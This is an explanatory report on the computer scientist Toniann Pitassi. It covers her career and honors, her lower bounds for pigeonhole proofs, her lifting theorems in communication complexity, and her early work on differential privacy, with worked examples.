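# Toniann Pitassi: career and work in complexity theory, privacy and algorithmic fairness

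## Education, posts and honors

Toniann Pitassi is a Canadian-American mathematician and computer scientist who studies how much time, memory, randomness or communication any method must use to solve a given problem. She is the Jeffrey L. and Brenda Bleustein Professor of Engineering at Columbia University in New York. Complexity theorists cite her for lower bounds, which are proofs that every method of a given kind needs at least a certain amount of some resource. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different people and groups, cite her as a co-author of two of the field's founding papers. She also co-wrote early papers on differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output.

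### Career

Pitassi comes from Pittsburgh. Columbia University's *CS Welcomes Three New Faculty* reports that she earned two degrees from Pennsylvania State University in 1985, a bachelor's in chemistry and computer science and a master's in computer science. She completed her doctorate at the University of Toronto in 1992 under Stephen Cook, whose work gave rise to the P versus NP problem.

According to *Toniann Pitassi's Webpage*, Pitassi then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Diego, two as an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Pittsburgh, with a joint appointment in computer science, and four in the computer science department at the University of Arizona. She dates her return to Toronto to the fall of 2001. The National Academy of Sciences gives 2000, which fits the lengths of her earlier posts, but her own date is more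 specific.

At Toronto she was a professor of computer science, again with a joint appointment in mathematics. She held the Bell Canada Chair in Information Systems from 2001 to 2021, according to Evarts (2022) in *Al Aho and Toni Pitassi Elected to the NAS*. "I never thought we'd end up in Canada for good," she told Gormely (2021) in *Vector Faculty Member Toni Pitassi is the recipient of the 2021 EATCS*.

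During the later Toronto years she was also a visiting professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The National Academy of Sciences dates the appointment from 2016 to 2022, while CIFAR's *Toniann Pitassi* lists a five-year membership from 2017 to 2022, and her own page does not mention Princeton. She seems to have visited repeatedly rather than moved there for the whole period, since the institute's *Faculty and Members 2020 2021* (2020) lists her in the School of Mathematics for only the first term of that year, with Toronto as her home university.

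Pitassi's fairness research also led to posts at two Toronto institutes. She joined the faculty of the Vector Institute, an artificial intelligence research center, and in 2019 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) named her a Canada CIFAR AI Chair there. She was also a research lead at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. That institute's biography of her, *Toniann Pitassi*, starts with fairness and biased data, whereas most others start with complexity theory and cover fairness at the end.

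In 2021 Pitassi moved to Columbia, where she belongs to both the theory group and the machine learning group. When she lectured at Toronto in November 2024, she was still a professor there, on leave. CIFAR also describes her chair as on leave.

Three of Pitassi's collaborators are important to the rest of this report. Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist at UC San Diego, wrote a 1993 paper on the length of proofs with her and Paul Beame, and worked with her again on a 2022 paper on reproducibility in machine learning. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, worked with her on privacy, fairness and the safe reuse of data. Richard Zemel, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the Vector Institute and served as its research director, is her husband and her co-author on fairness. He joined Columbia at the same time as she did. Theoretical computer scientists normally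 list authors alphabetically, as her former student Robere (2024) notes in his curriculum vitae, so the order of names on most of these papers does not show who contributed what.

### P versus NP and the length of proofs

The problem behind much of Pitassi's work is whether every question whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Anyone given such a group can check it quickly, pair by pair. But there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a much better way to find one.

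P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution within the same kind of bound. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether the two classes are the same. Tens of thousands of problems, including the search for groups of friends, are equivalent in difficulty, so a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all.

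Cook approached the question through logic in 1971. One of the equivalent problems, satisfiability, is to decide whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true, where the formula is built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A setting that works is easy to check. Logicians call a formula that is true under every setting a tautology. The obvious way to confirm that a formula is a tautology is to write out every setting, but a formula with 100 variables has more than 10³⁰ of them. A proof can avoid listing them all, and the natural question is how much shorter than the full list it can be.

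Cook and Robert Reckhow turned this into a field in a 1979 paper. They defined a proof system as any fast procedure that takes a formula and a purported proof and accepts or rejects the pair. The procedure must accept at least one proof for every tautology and none for any other formula. Textbook logic, with its axioms and rules of inference, fits the definition, and so do systems that reason with polynomials or linear inequalities. Proof complexity is the study of how long the shortest proof of a statement must be in a given system.

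Showing that no proof system has a short proof of every tautology would also show that P and NP differ. A proof is short here if its length is at most a fixed power of the formula's length. Suppose that P equals NP. Then some fast algorithm decides satisfiability, and it also recognizes tautologies, because a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation has no satisfying setting. The record of the algorithm's run is a short proof, which anyone can check by repeating the steps. So if P equals NP, some proof system has a short proof of every tautology.

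This route is demanding because the claim that no proof system has short proofs of all tautologies is at least as strong as the claim that P differs from NP, and it could be false even if P and NP do differ. A lower bound for one proof system rules out all algorithms whose runs translate into proofs of that kind with little increase in length, but it does not settle the claim, since someone may devise a stronger system. Pitassi (2024), in *Proof Complexity*, a public lecture at Toronto, argued more broadly that proof systems are hidden behind many basic problems in mathematics and computer science, and that the complexity of the proofs closely reflects the difficulty of the problem.

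In 2021 she told Gormely that solving P versus NP was the goal behind her career, but said, "I don't know if it's attainable in my lifetime." She explained that a proof that the classes differ has to cover even methods nobody has thought of yet, "characterizing every single efficient algorithm and then ruling it out". Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, counts three proven barriers, each of which excludes a family of proof techniques. Researchers therefore study restricted models, such as a single proof system, where lower bounds are achievable.

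The P versus NP problem was still open in December 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart that Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s. The proofs establish that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers by nearly the same formula as the determinant, which does have efficient circuits. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that the result raised his confidence that P differs from NP from 95% to 96%, but would not guess whether a proof of that was a day or a year away. Fortnow, writing on December 3, does not expect to see one in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. He argues, much as Pitassi does, that a proof must rule out every possible efficient algorithm and that no good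 approach exists. Valiant's problem, in its general form, had also resisted proof for more than forty years.

### Counting the bits that two parties exchange

Much of Pitassi's other work is in communication complexity, the study of how many bits two or more parties must exchange to compute a function of their joint inputs. In the basic setting, Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and agree on a protocol in advance. Each can do unlimited computation alone, and only the bits they exchange are counted, in the worst case. Alice can always send Bob her whole string, so about n bits are always enough, and researchers study whether a protocol can use fewer.

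To determine without error whether their n-bit strings are equal, Alice and Bob must exchange at least n bits in the worst case. The argument is a simple example of a lower-bound proof. If the protocol always used fewer than n bits, there would be fewer possible conversations than strings, so two different strings, x and y, would produce the same conversation when both parties hold x as when both hold y. If Alice held x and Bob held y, that same conversation would occur, and they would wrongly conclude that their strings are equal. If they may toss coins and accept a small chance of error, a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of n is enough.

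The communication model is appealing because researchers can prove statements about every possible protocol, which is rarely possible for general algorithms. In certain proof systems, a short proof also yields a protocol that uses little communication, so a lower bound on communication implies a lower bound on proof length. Pitassi has worked in both directions, and her lifting theorems, which turn lower bounds in a simpler model into lower bounds on communication, are among her best-known results.

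### Honors

Pitassi received her first major recognition early in her career, when she was invited to speak at the 1998 International Congress of Mathematicians in Berlin. She lectured on unsolvable systems of equations and proof complexity. The Association for Computing Machinery named her one of its 56 new fellows for 2018 for her contributions to research and education in computational and proof complexity. Less than one per cent of the association's members are fellows. "Proof complexity is aiming to understand the inherent limits of computation," she explained in the U of T News article *U of T computer science faculty member named to elite global fellowship*.

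The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) gave Pitassi its lifetime achievement award in 2021. The award committee first credited her lifting theorems with transforming what researchers know about communication and about decision trees, algorithms that read input bits one at a time and are measured by how many they read (EATCS, 2021). In proof complexity, it cited the proof systems she introduced, her lower bounds on the pigeonhole principle, and new algorithms for satisfiability. Finally, it praised her work on fairness for concepts based on causal modelling.

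The award citation simplifies her record in two ways. Most of the results were joint, but the committee wrote as though they were hers alone. The paper that introduced Stabbing Planes, one of the proof systems the committee names, has seven authors, according to Robere's publication list. The committee also placed her turn to fairness in "the past few years", but the first of her founding papers on the subject had appeared in 2012. A second, from 2013, won an award in 2023.

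Pitassi was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in May 2022. The Academy honored all 120 of that year's new U.S. members for the same "distinguished and continuing achievements in original research". Its biographical note lists computer and information sciences as her primary field and mathematics as her secondary field, and describes her work on privacy, fairness and the reuse of data as well as on proofs.

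Two of Pitassi's doctoral students have won the Distinguished Dissertation Award of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS), which goes to at most three theses a year. Göös won in 2017 for a thesis that derives lower bounds on communication from decision trees. Robert Robere, whose advisers were Pitassi and her own supervisor, Cook, won in 2019 for a thesis on monotone computation, in which circuits may not use negation. These years come from EATCS; CIFAR dates the awards to 2015 and 2017. In 2023 Robere helped organize ToniCS, a workshop in honor of Pitassi's work, at the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

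## Lower bounds on proofs and communication

The pigeonhole principle states that if n + 1 pigeons fly into n holes, at least two of them share a hole. Although the principle is obvious, its shortest propositional proof can be very long. Propositional proofs contain only true-or-false variables and the connectives that join them, so they have no direct way to express counting. Pitassi showed in her first major result, from her last years as a doctoral student, that the shortest proof is exponentially long in a broad class of proofs.

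### Three pigeons and two holes

With three pigeons and two holes, there are six variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. For example, P₁₂ is true when pigeon 1 is in hole 2. The claim that every pigeon has its own hole becomes nine clauses.

| Requirement | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Every pigeon has a hole | P₁₁ or P₁₂; P₂₁ or P₂₂; P₃₁ or P₃₂ |
| No two pigeons share hole 1 | not P₁₁ or not P₂₁; not P₁₁ or not P₃₁; not P₂₁ or not P₃₁ |
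| No two pigeons share hole 2 | not P₁₂ or not P₂₂; not P₁₂ or not P₃₂; not P₂₂ or not P₃₂ |

No setting of the variables satisfies all nine clauses. If pigeon 1 is in hole 1, the hole clauses keep pigeons 2 and 3 out of it, so both must be in hole 2, which the hole clauses also forbid. The same argument works if pigeon 1 is in hole 2. A proof of the principle for a given n derives a contradiction from the corresponding clauses, which use n(n + 1) variables.

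A Frege proof is a textbook-style logic proof, written as a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. The cut rule, for example, derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". The size of a proof is roughly the number of symbols in it. Its depth is the number of layers of connectives in its most deeply nested formula, where a single "or" may join any number of parts. For example, "P₁₁ or P₁₂" has one layer, and an "or" of negated "or"s has three. A family of proofs has constant depth if the number of layers stays fixed as n grows.

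In *Exponential Lower Bounds for the Pigeonhole Principle* (1993), Pitassi, Beame and Impagliazzo proved that, for large n, every depth-d Frege proof of the principle has size at least exp(k·n^ε), where ε = 1/6^(d+c) and k and c are positive constants. At any fixed depth, the bound is exponential in a fixed power of n, but each additional level of depth divides the exponent ε by six.

The bound applies to constant-depth Frege proofs. Summaries sometimes omit this condition, but the statement is false without it, because in 1987 Sam Buss constructed Frege proofs of the principle with size polynomial in n and depth that grows like log n. The 1993 bound also limits how shallow polynomial-size proofs can be. For these proofs, n^ε can be at most proportional to log n, so 6^(d+c) must be at least about log n / log log n, and the depth must grow at least as fast as log log n.

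### How random restrictions defeat a short proof

The argument assumes that a short proof of depth d exists. Most of the holes are then paired with pigeons at random. The variable for each chosen pair is set to true, and every other variable that involves a paired pigeon or hole is set to false. The remaining variables describe a smaller pigeonhole problem. Each round leaves about n^(1/6) of the n holes unpaired, which is why sixes appear in the bound.

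Fixing so many variables simplifies the formulas. With very high probability, an "or" of many small "and"s becomes a shallow decision tree, which at each step looks up either the hole of one pigeon or the pigeon in one hole. Johan Håstad had proved a "switching lemma" of this kind for variables fixed independently of one another. Pairings are harder because learning that one variable is still free makes other variables with the same pigeon or hole more likely to be free too. Pitassi and her co-authors proved a version that holds despite this dependence. The chance that any one formula fails to simplify is so small that, if the proof is short, some single pairing simplifies every formula in it.

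Once a formula is a decision tree, negating it only requires swapping the 0s and 1s at the ends of its branches. The result is again an "or" of small "and"s, which merges with the "or" above it, so the depth falls by one. The swapped tree is not exactly the negation, because its branches are built as if every pigeon has a hole, while even the best real placement leaves one pigeon out. For a tree of height h, the two can differ on a fraction h/(n + 1) of these best placements. Each rule contains at most one negation, so each step of the simplified proof is still valid for almost all of these placements.

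After d − 2 rounds, every formula is an "or" of small "and"s. The original clauses have all become the constant "true", since a tree that looks up a pigeon always finds a hole for it, but the last line is still "false". Pitassi and colleagues repeatedly split the proof into two parts of comparable size, fixing a few more variables each time, until they found a step that leads from two true premises to a false conclusion. That step is not valid for any placement, but every step was supposed to be valid for more than half of them, so the short proof cannot exist.

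### Who proved what first

Miklós Ajtai proved in 1988 that constant-depth Frege proofs of the pigeonhole principle must be larger than any polynomial, although the EATCS award citation credits Pitassi with the first nontrivial lower bounds for these systems. Ajtai used nonstandard models of arithmetic, and his bound was only barely superpolynomial. Pitassi, Stephen Bellantoni and Alasdair Urquhart then found a more direct proof, without substantially strengthening the bound. Jan Krajíček had also obtained an exponential bound for constant-depth Frege proofs, but for less natural formulas that changed with the depth of the system. Pitassi's paper improved on these results by proving an exponential bound for one natural principle at every fixed depth.

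Pitassi and colleagues issued their proof as a Toronto technical report in 1991, and Krajíček, Pavel Pudlák and Alan Woods reached the same result independently. The two groups published a joint conference version, *Exponential Lower Bounds for the Pigeonhole Principle* (Beame, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1992).

The EATCS citation also mentions the weak pigeonhole principle, in which the pigeons far outnumber the holes. The 1993 proof extends to n + c pigeons for a constant c, but not to 2n, where the principle is much easier to prove. Jeff Paris, Alex Wilkie and Woods had shown that it has constant-depth proofs only slightly larger than polynomial, and the 1993 paper left open whether polynomial size is possible.

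### What the bound rules out

Many practical search programs work by backtracking: they divide the possibilities according to some property, search each part and back up when they reach a dead end. Beame and colleagues pointed out that a failed backtracking search translates into a Frege proof. Their bound therefore implies that every backtracking algorithm that branches on properties expressible by constant-depth formulas takes exponential time on the pigeonhole clauses. They suggested that automatic theorem provers should learn to recognize problems that require counting, and branch on formulas that can express it.

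The lower bound also implies that no general procedure converts pigeonhole arguments into more constructive proofs, although a conversion may exist in a particular case. Inverses modulo a prime are one such case. Let p be a prime and let a be an integer from 1 to p − 1. Multiplication by a modulo p never sends two different remainders to the same remainder, so by the pigeonhole principle it must reach every remainder, including 1. This proves that some b satisfies ab = 1 modulo p, but gives no better way to find b than trying every candidate. Euclid's algorithm proves the same fact and computes b quickly.

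### Later bounds

The matching principle states that an odd number of points cannot be divided into pairs. Pitassi and Beame's 1993 paper *An Exponential Separation between the Matching Principle and the Pigeonhole Principle* showed that constant-depth proofs of this principle remain exponentially long even if the pigeonhole principle is available as an axiom.

Pitassi returned to Frege proofs much later, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. In 2016 she, Benjamin Rossman, Rocco Servedio and Li-Yang Tan raised the lower bound on the depth of polynomial-size proofs of formulas built on highly connected graphs from log log n to a power of log n. In a 2021 paper, she, Prasanna Ramakrishnan and Tan examined the tradeoff between the number of lines in a proof and the length of those lines.

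None of these methods has worked for a modest extension of the proof system in which formulas may also contain gates that count modulo a prime. When Byramji and Impagliazzo (2025) reviewed the problem in *Lower Bounds for Bit Pigeonhole Principles in Bounded-Depth Resolution over Parities*, no one had proved even a superpolynomial lower bound for this extension. They studied a weaker system, whose lines are "or"s of linear equations modulo 2, and a version of the pigeonhole principle in which each pigeon's hole number is written in binary. They showed that if the longest chain of steps in a proof has length D, the proof's size is at least exponential in n²/D. This bound is large only when D is well below n².

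### Algebraic and geometric proof systems

Pitassi also helped design proof systems that replace logical formulas with algebra or geometry. In Nullstellensatz, which she introduced with Beame, Impagliazzo, Krajíček and Pudlák in the 1990s, a clause such as "P₁₁ or P₁₂" becomes the equation (1 − P₁₁)(1 − P₁₂) = 0. A refutation multiplies such equations by polynomials and adds the results to get 1 = 0. The Ideal Proof System, which she devised with Joshua Grochow, writes refutations as circuits of additions and multiplications, often far more compactly. Stabbing Planes, a geometric system that models integer-programming software, splits a search on whether a linear expression is at most b − 1 or at least b. This split loses no whole-number solutions.

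Grochow and Pitassi showed that a superpolynomial lower bound for the Ideal Proof System would settle Valiant's question about the permanent. The implication runs in only one direction, so the proofs of November 2026 do not supply such a bound. *Hard CNF Instances for Ideal Proof Systems* (Hakoniemi, Limaye and Tzameret, 2026) noted that earlier bounds for the system and its restricted versions covered only purely algebraic formulas, not translations of ordinary clauses. *Lower Bounds against the Ideal Proof System in Finite Fields* (Elbaz, Govindasamy, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed that, over finite fields, a lower bound for sufficiently strong constant-depth versions of the system, even on a purely algebraic instance, would yield one for constant-depth Frege proofs with counting gates, which is an unsolved problem.

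### From decision trees to protocols

Lifting theorems are useful because lower bounds are often much easier to prove for decision trees than for communication protocols. Pitassi proved her best-known lifting theorems with Thomas Watson and her student Mika Göös.

A function f of N bits becomes a two-party problem when each input bit is replaced by the output of a "gadget", a small function whose input is divided between Alice and Bob. In the index gadget, Bob holds a table of m bits and Alice holds a pointer, a number from 1 to m. The gadget outputs the table entry at that position. Neither party sees the other's input. With N gadgets, Alice has N pointers, Bob has N tables, and they must compute f on the N output bits.

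They can always do this by following a decision tree for f. Whenever the tree reads a bit, Alice sends the corresponding pointer and Bob replies with the table entry. If each table has 1,024 entries, a pointer takes 10 bits and the reply takes one, so each query uses 11 bits. A tree that makes 100 queries gives a protocol of 1,100 bits. Choosing the next query requires no communication, since both parties know the tree and every answer so far.

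Whether they can do much better depends on the gadget. Suppose each hidden bit were instead the sum, modulo 2, of one bit held by Alice and one held by Bob, and f were the parity of all N hidden bits. A decision tree must read every hidden bit, but Alice can send Bob just the parity of her bits, and he can work out the answer. This gadget is so simple that the parties need not treat the hidden bits one at a time.

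Göös, Pitassi and Watson proved that the index gadget allows no such shortcuts when m is a sufficiently large power of N. Every deterministic protocol must then exchange at least a constant fraction of q·log m bits, where q is the number of queries that the best decision tree for f makes in the worst case, so following the tree is optimal up to a constant factor. Because the table must grow with N, a table of 1,024 entries illustrates the simulation but is not enough by itself to guarantee the lower bound.

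The proof turns any protocol into a decision tree that follows the conversation and tracks how much the conversation has revealed about each pointer. While the conversation has revealed little about a pointer, the pointer could still refer to many positions in a large table, and the hidden bit could be 0 or 1. Once the conversation has revealed too much, the tree queries that bit. Revealing that much about a pointer takes roughly log m bits of conversation, so a protocol that exchanges C bits yields a tree with about C/log m queries. If f requires more queries than that, the protocol cannot exist.

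Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie proved the earliest lifting theorem of this kind in the 1990s, also with the index gadget. EATCS credits Pitassi with developing lifting theorems and does not mention Raz and McKenzie. *Lifting for Arbitrary Gadgets* (2025) is more exact, stating that Göös, Pitassi and Watson simplified the earlier proof and used it to obtain new separations.

### A problem that lifting settled

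One of those separations answered an old question about communication. A two-party function can be written as a grid, with a row for each of Alice's inputs and a column for each of Bob's. The input pairs that lead to the same conversation form a rectangle, which is the set of cells where some set of rows meets some set of columns, and the function has a single value on it. *Mathematical and computational perspectives on the Boolean and binary rank* (Parnas, 2026) defines the partition number as the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangles that together contain all the 1s and no 0s. For example, a 3-by-3 grid whose only 0s are in two opposite corners has a partition number of three.

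A protocol that exchanges c bits has at most 2^c possible conversations, so c is at least the logarithm of the partition number. Earlier work had shown that a number of bits proportional to the square of this logarithm is always enough. In 2015 Göös, Pitassi and Watson constructed functions that require nearly that many. They first found a similar gap for decision trees, where it is easier to establish, and then lifted it to communication protocols.

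The result also constrains a conjecture by László Lovász and Michael Saks that communication is bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the grid's rank. That power must be at least 2, because the rank is never larger than the partition number.

### Smaller gadgets and more kinds of protocol

The large table weakens the applications of lifting because it makes the inputs much longer without making f any harder. Pitassi, Shachar Lovett, Raghu Meka, Ian Mertz and Jiapeng Zhang reduced the table to a size proportional to N log N, according to *On Disperser/Lifting Properties of the Index and Inner-Product Functions* (2022). Ideally, the table would have constant size. The index gadget is a natural candidate for this because it can simulate any other gadget if Bob's table lists that gadget's output for each of Alice's possible inputs. Any lifting theorem with a constant-size gadget would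 therefore imply one for a constant-size index gadget.

Part of that goal can be achieved if the theorem starts from a weaker measure than the number of queries. *Lifting for Arbitrary Gadgets* gives a bound based on sensitivity, the largest number of bits of a single input that each change the value of f when flipped alone. The bound holds for every gadget whose communication complexity is at least a certain constant. In proof complexity, Byramji and Impagliazzo used a constant-size gadget to lift lower bounds to their proof system based on linear equations.

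Göös, Pitassi and Watson extended lifting to randomized protocols in 2017, again with large tables. *Query-to-Communication Lifting Using Low-Discrepancy Gadgets* (2019), which Pitassi wrote with Chattopadhyay, Filmus, Koroth and others, covers a broader class of gadgets. With one of these, the inner product gadget, Alice and Bob each need only a number of bits proportional to log N.

Watson (2026) writes in *Pseudodeterminism and MA ≠ NP^BPP in Communication Complexity* that lifting theorems now exist for deterministic, nondeterministic, randomized and several other kinds of protocol, but not for pseudodeterministic ones. A pseudodeterministic protocol may toss coins, but on each input it must give the same answer with high probability, even when either answer is acceptable.

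Watson's example shows that this requirement can greatly increase the number of bits a decision tree must read. Suppose that one half of an n-bit string contains at least n/3 ones and the other half contains none, and the task is to say which half has the ones. A randomized decision tree needs only a few random reads. A pseudodeterministic tree must also give a consistent answer on the string of all zeros, say "right". Now change zeros in the left half to ones, one at a time, always choosing the zero that the tree is least likely to read. If the tree reads at most n/20 bits, it is unlikely to read the changed bit, so its probability of answering "right" stays above 1/3. Because its answer must be consistent, that probability must then be at least 2/3. After n/3 changes the correct answer is "left", but the tree still answers "right" with probability at least 2/3, so n/20 reads are not enough.

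A suitable lifting theorem would immediately imply the corresponding gap for communication. Watson instead had to adapt this argument to protocols step by step.

Lifting is least developed for protocols with more than two parties. In the number-on-forehead model, each player sees every input except their own, as if it were written on their forehead. The players share so much information that lower bounds are hard to prove, and strong ones would have consequences for several major open problems. Pitassi was among those who asked whether lifting could work in this model. In *Deterministic Lifting Theorems for One-Way Number-on-Forehead Communication*, Yang and Zhang (2025) gave the first positive answer, for protocols in which each player speaks once in a fixed order. Their theorem starts from two-party communication rather than from decision trees.

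Yang and Zhang lifted the equality problem to obtain an explicit task that players with shared random coins can solve with a constant number of bits. Without randomness, a fixed number of players must exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of their inputs. Pitassi, Beame and two colleagues had shown in 2010 that large gaps of this kind exist for three players, but they did not give an explicit function. *Randomized Lifting for One-Way Number-on-Forehead Communication* (Wang, 2026) extended the one-way theorem to randomized protocols. Yang and Zhang described the problem as wide open for players who may speak repeatedly and in any order.

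Pitassi's recent work includes lower bounds for data structures. In *Stronger Cell Probe Lower Bounds via Local PRGs* (2025), Pitassi, Oliver Korten and Impagliazzo studied a model that counts only the memory cells a data structure reads. Their method uses local pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits.

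## Differential privacy and reliable data analysis

Pitassi's early work on differential privacy includes two papers from 2010. In *The limits of two-party differential privacy*, Andrew McGregor, Ilya Mironov, Pitassi and three colleagues used communication complexity to study differential privacy when two parties each hold confidential data. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor, Pitassi and Guy Rothblum showed how to publish a running count of private events. According to the papers' footnotes, Pitassi did part of the work on both while visiting Microsoft Research, where Dwork worked, and the Canadian funding council NSERC supported her research.

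### The definition

Let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except for one person's record, and let K be a randomized procedure that publishes something about the data. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, one person's participation can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely. Approximate differential privacy is a looser version that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. For a data set of n people, δ should be much smaller than 1/n. Harrison and Leeman (2026) point out in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that a procedure that publishes the raw data of one randomly chosen person satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

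The standard way to publish a count privately is to add Laplace noise, whose probability density at z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). One person changes the count by at most 1, and a shift of 1 changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has an average size of 1/ε, however many people are in the data.

### Two parties without a trusted curator

Suppose Alice knows which of n people have a certain disease, and Bob knows which of them take a certain drug. Each holds this information as a string of n bits, and the Hamming distance between the strings is the number of people whose two bits differ. A trusted curator who saw both strings could publish this distance with an average error of 1/ε. Without a curator, Alice and Bob must talk to each other, and everything each of them sees must be a differentially private function of the other's string.

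McGregor and colleagues proved that the error must then be at least proportional to √n/log n. For a million people, √n is 1,000, while a curator's average error is 1 when ε = 1.

The reason is that a private conversation leaves each party uncertain about every bit of the other's string. If the strings are random, then after the conversation even someone who knows all but one of Alice's bits can guess the last one with odds of at most e^ε to 1. To Bob, her string still looks much like n coin tosses, and the number of heads in n tosses typically varies by an amount proportional to √n.

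This is not yet a proof, because the conversation may leave Alice's bits correlated, and their variations might cancel. McGregor and colleagues ruled this out by generalizing a theorem of Umesh Vazirani. They took the number of positions where both strings have a 1 and divided it by a whole number m of about √n/log n. Given the conversation and his own string, Bob still finds every remainder from 0 to m − 1 almost equally likely, so he cannot estimate the number to within much less than m. The same limit applies to the Hamming distance, because Alice and Bob can convert one number into the other by privately announcing how many 1s they each hold.

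Communication complexity provides another proof. An ε-differentially private conversation reveals at most 3εn bits about the two strings. If a private protocol had an error well below √n, Alice and Bob could use it to tell whether their strings differ in fewer than n/2 − √n positions or more than n/2 + √n. Any protocol that can do this reveals information proportional to n, which a private protocol cannot do if ε is small enough. George and Wu (2012) present this argument in *Foundations of Communication Complexity*, a set of Toronto lecture notes. The argument removes the logarithm from the bound but does not cover approximate privacy.

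Randomized response, a simple method, comes close to the limit. Alice flips each of her bits with a fixed probability slightly below one half and sends Bob the result. Bob corrects for the known flip rate, but an error proportional to √n/ε remains.

### The 2011 correction

McGregor and colleagues also showed that the gap between two parties and a curator can be much larger than √n. They started from a yes-or-no function that requires extensive communication and encoded its inputs so that any two valid inputs differ in many positions. This let them define a numerical function that changes by at most 1 when one bit changes, yet differs by an amount proportional to n between "yes" and "no" inputs. A curator can publish this function's value with an error of about 1/ε, but two parties need an error proportional to n because a better estimate would reveal the yes-or-no answer.

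The 2010 version claimed this result for approximate privacy too, but Anindya De found a counterexample to a key lemma. McGregor, Mironov and colleagues (2011) withdrew the claim in a corrected version of *The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy*. The mistake did not affect the bound for Hamming distance.

The withdrawn claim would also have shown how much cryptography can help. If privacy only has to hold against adversaries with limited computing power, Alice and Bob can use cryptography to simulate a curator, with constant error. The natural counterpart of this weaker guarantee is approximate privacy, so a gap for pure privacy alone does not measure the benefit of cryptography. McGregor and colleagues left open how large the gap can be.

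Later work established which cryptographic tools are necessary. *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021) showed that any protocol that beats the limit for Hamming distance can be turned into a key-agreement protocol, in which two strangers establish a secret over a public channel. Haitner, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *Mildly Accurate Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer*, studied the inner product, a closely related measure of how well two strings agree. They proved that an error below about n^(1/6) requires oblivious transfer, a stronger tool that lets a receiver take one of two messages without the sender learning which. With oblivious transfer, the parties can reduce the error to a constant. Nobody knows whether errors between n^(1/6) and √n also require oblivious transfer.

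In *Quantum Advantage for Two-Party Differential Privacy*, Alabi and Khabiboulline (2026) achieved constant error for Hamming distance without cryptographic assumptions by having the parties exchange quantum states. A party cannot in general copy a quantum state and return the original undisturbed, as it could with an ordinary message. The protocol is private only if both parties return the states as prescribed. A dishonest party can measure the first message and quit, and it is unknown whether quantum communication helps against such behavior.

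Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Combine Our Data?*, used the link between privacy and information to study two institutions that are considering pooling their records. The institutions want to know whether a single classifier can fit both data sets perfectly or must make at least t mistakes on them. A curator holding both data sets can tell these cases apart when t is about 1/ε. For classifiers that compare a number with a cutoff, two parties without a curator need t to be about (log log m)/ε, where m is the number of possible values. The extra factor is small, since log₂ log₂ m is only 6 for 64-bit numbers. For linear classifiers in a fixed higher dimension, the factor can grow with log m instead, and log₂ m is 64 for 64-bit numbers.

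### Counting events as they happen

Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum considered a website where people check whether they might have H1N1 flu. Health officials want a running count of reported cases, but no one should be able to tell from the published counts whether a case occurred at a given moment. In the general problem, each of T time steps contains either one event or none, and the algorithm must publish an estimate of the total so far after every step.

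Two obvious methods produce large errors. If the algorithm adds separate noise to each of the T running totals, the noise must be about T times as large as for a single total, because an event at step 1 affects all of them. If it adds noise to each step's count and sums the results, each event affects only one noisy number, but the last total contains T separate errors, which together are about √T times as large as one.

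A better method is to count events in blocks of different lengths. With eight steps, there are 15 blocks.

| Block length | Blocks of time steps |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1–8 |
| 4 | 1–4, 5–8 |
| 2 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The algorithm adds noise to each block's count once. The total at step 7 is the sum of the noisy counts for blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it includes three noise terms instead of seven. An event at step 3 affects only four blocks: 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8.

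In general, an event affects 1 + log T blocks, with logarithms to base 2. Privacy losses add up, so each block is allowed a loss of only ε/(1 + log T), which requires noise of scale (1 + log T)/ε. Each published total is the sum of at most about log T blocks. The sum of independent errors typically grows with the square root of their number, so the typical error in a total is about √(log T) · (log T)/ε, or (log T)^1.5/ε.

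For about a million steps (T = 2²⁰) and ε = 1, the noise in the count has a standard deviation of at most about 133. Adding noise to every step instead would give a standard deviation of about 1,450 by the end, and adding separate noise to every running total would give about 1.5 million. For T = 8 the noise would obscure the count, so the method is useful only for long streams with many events.

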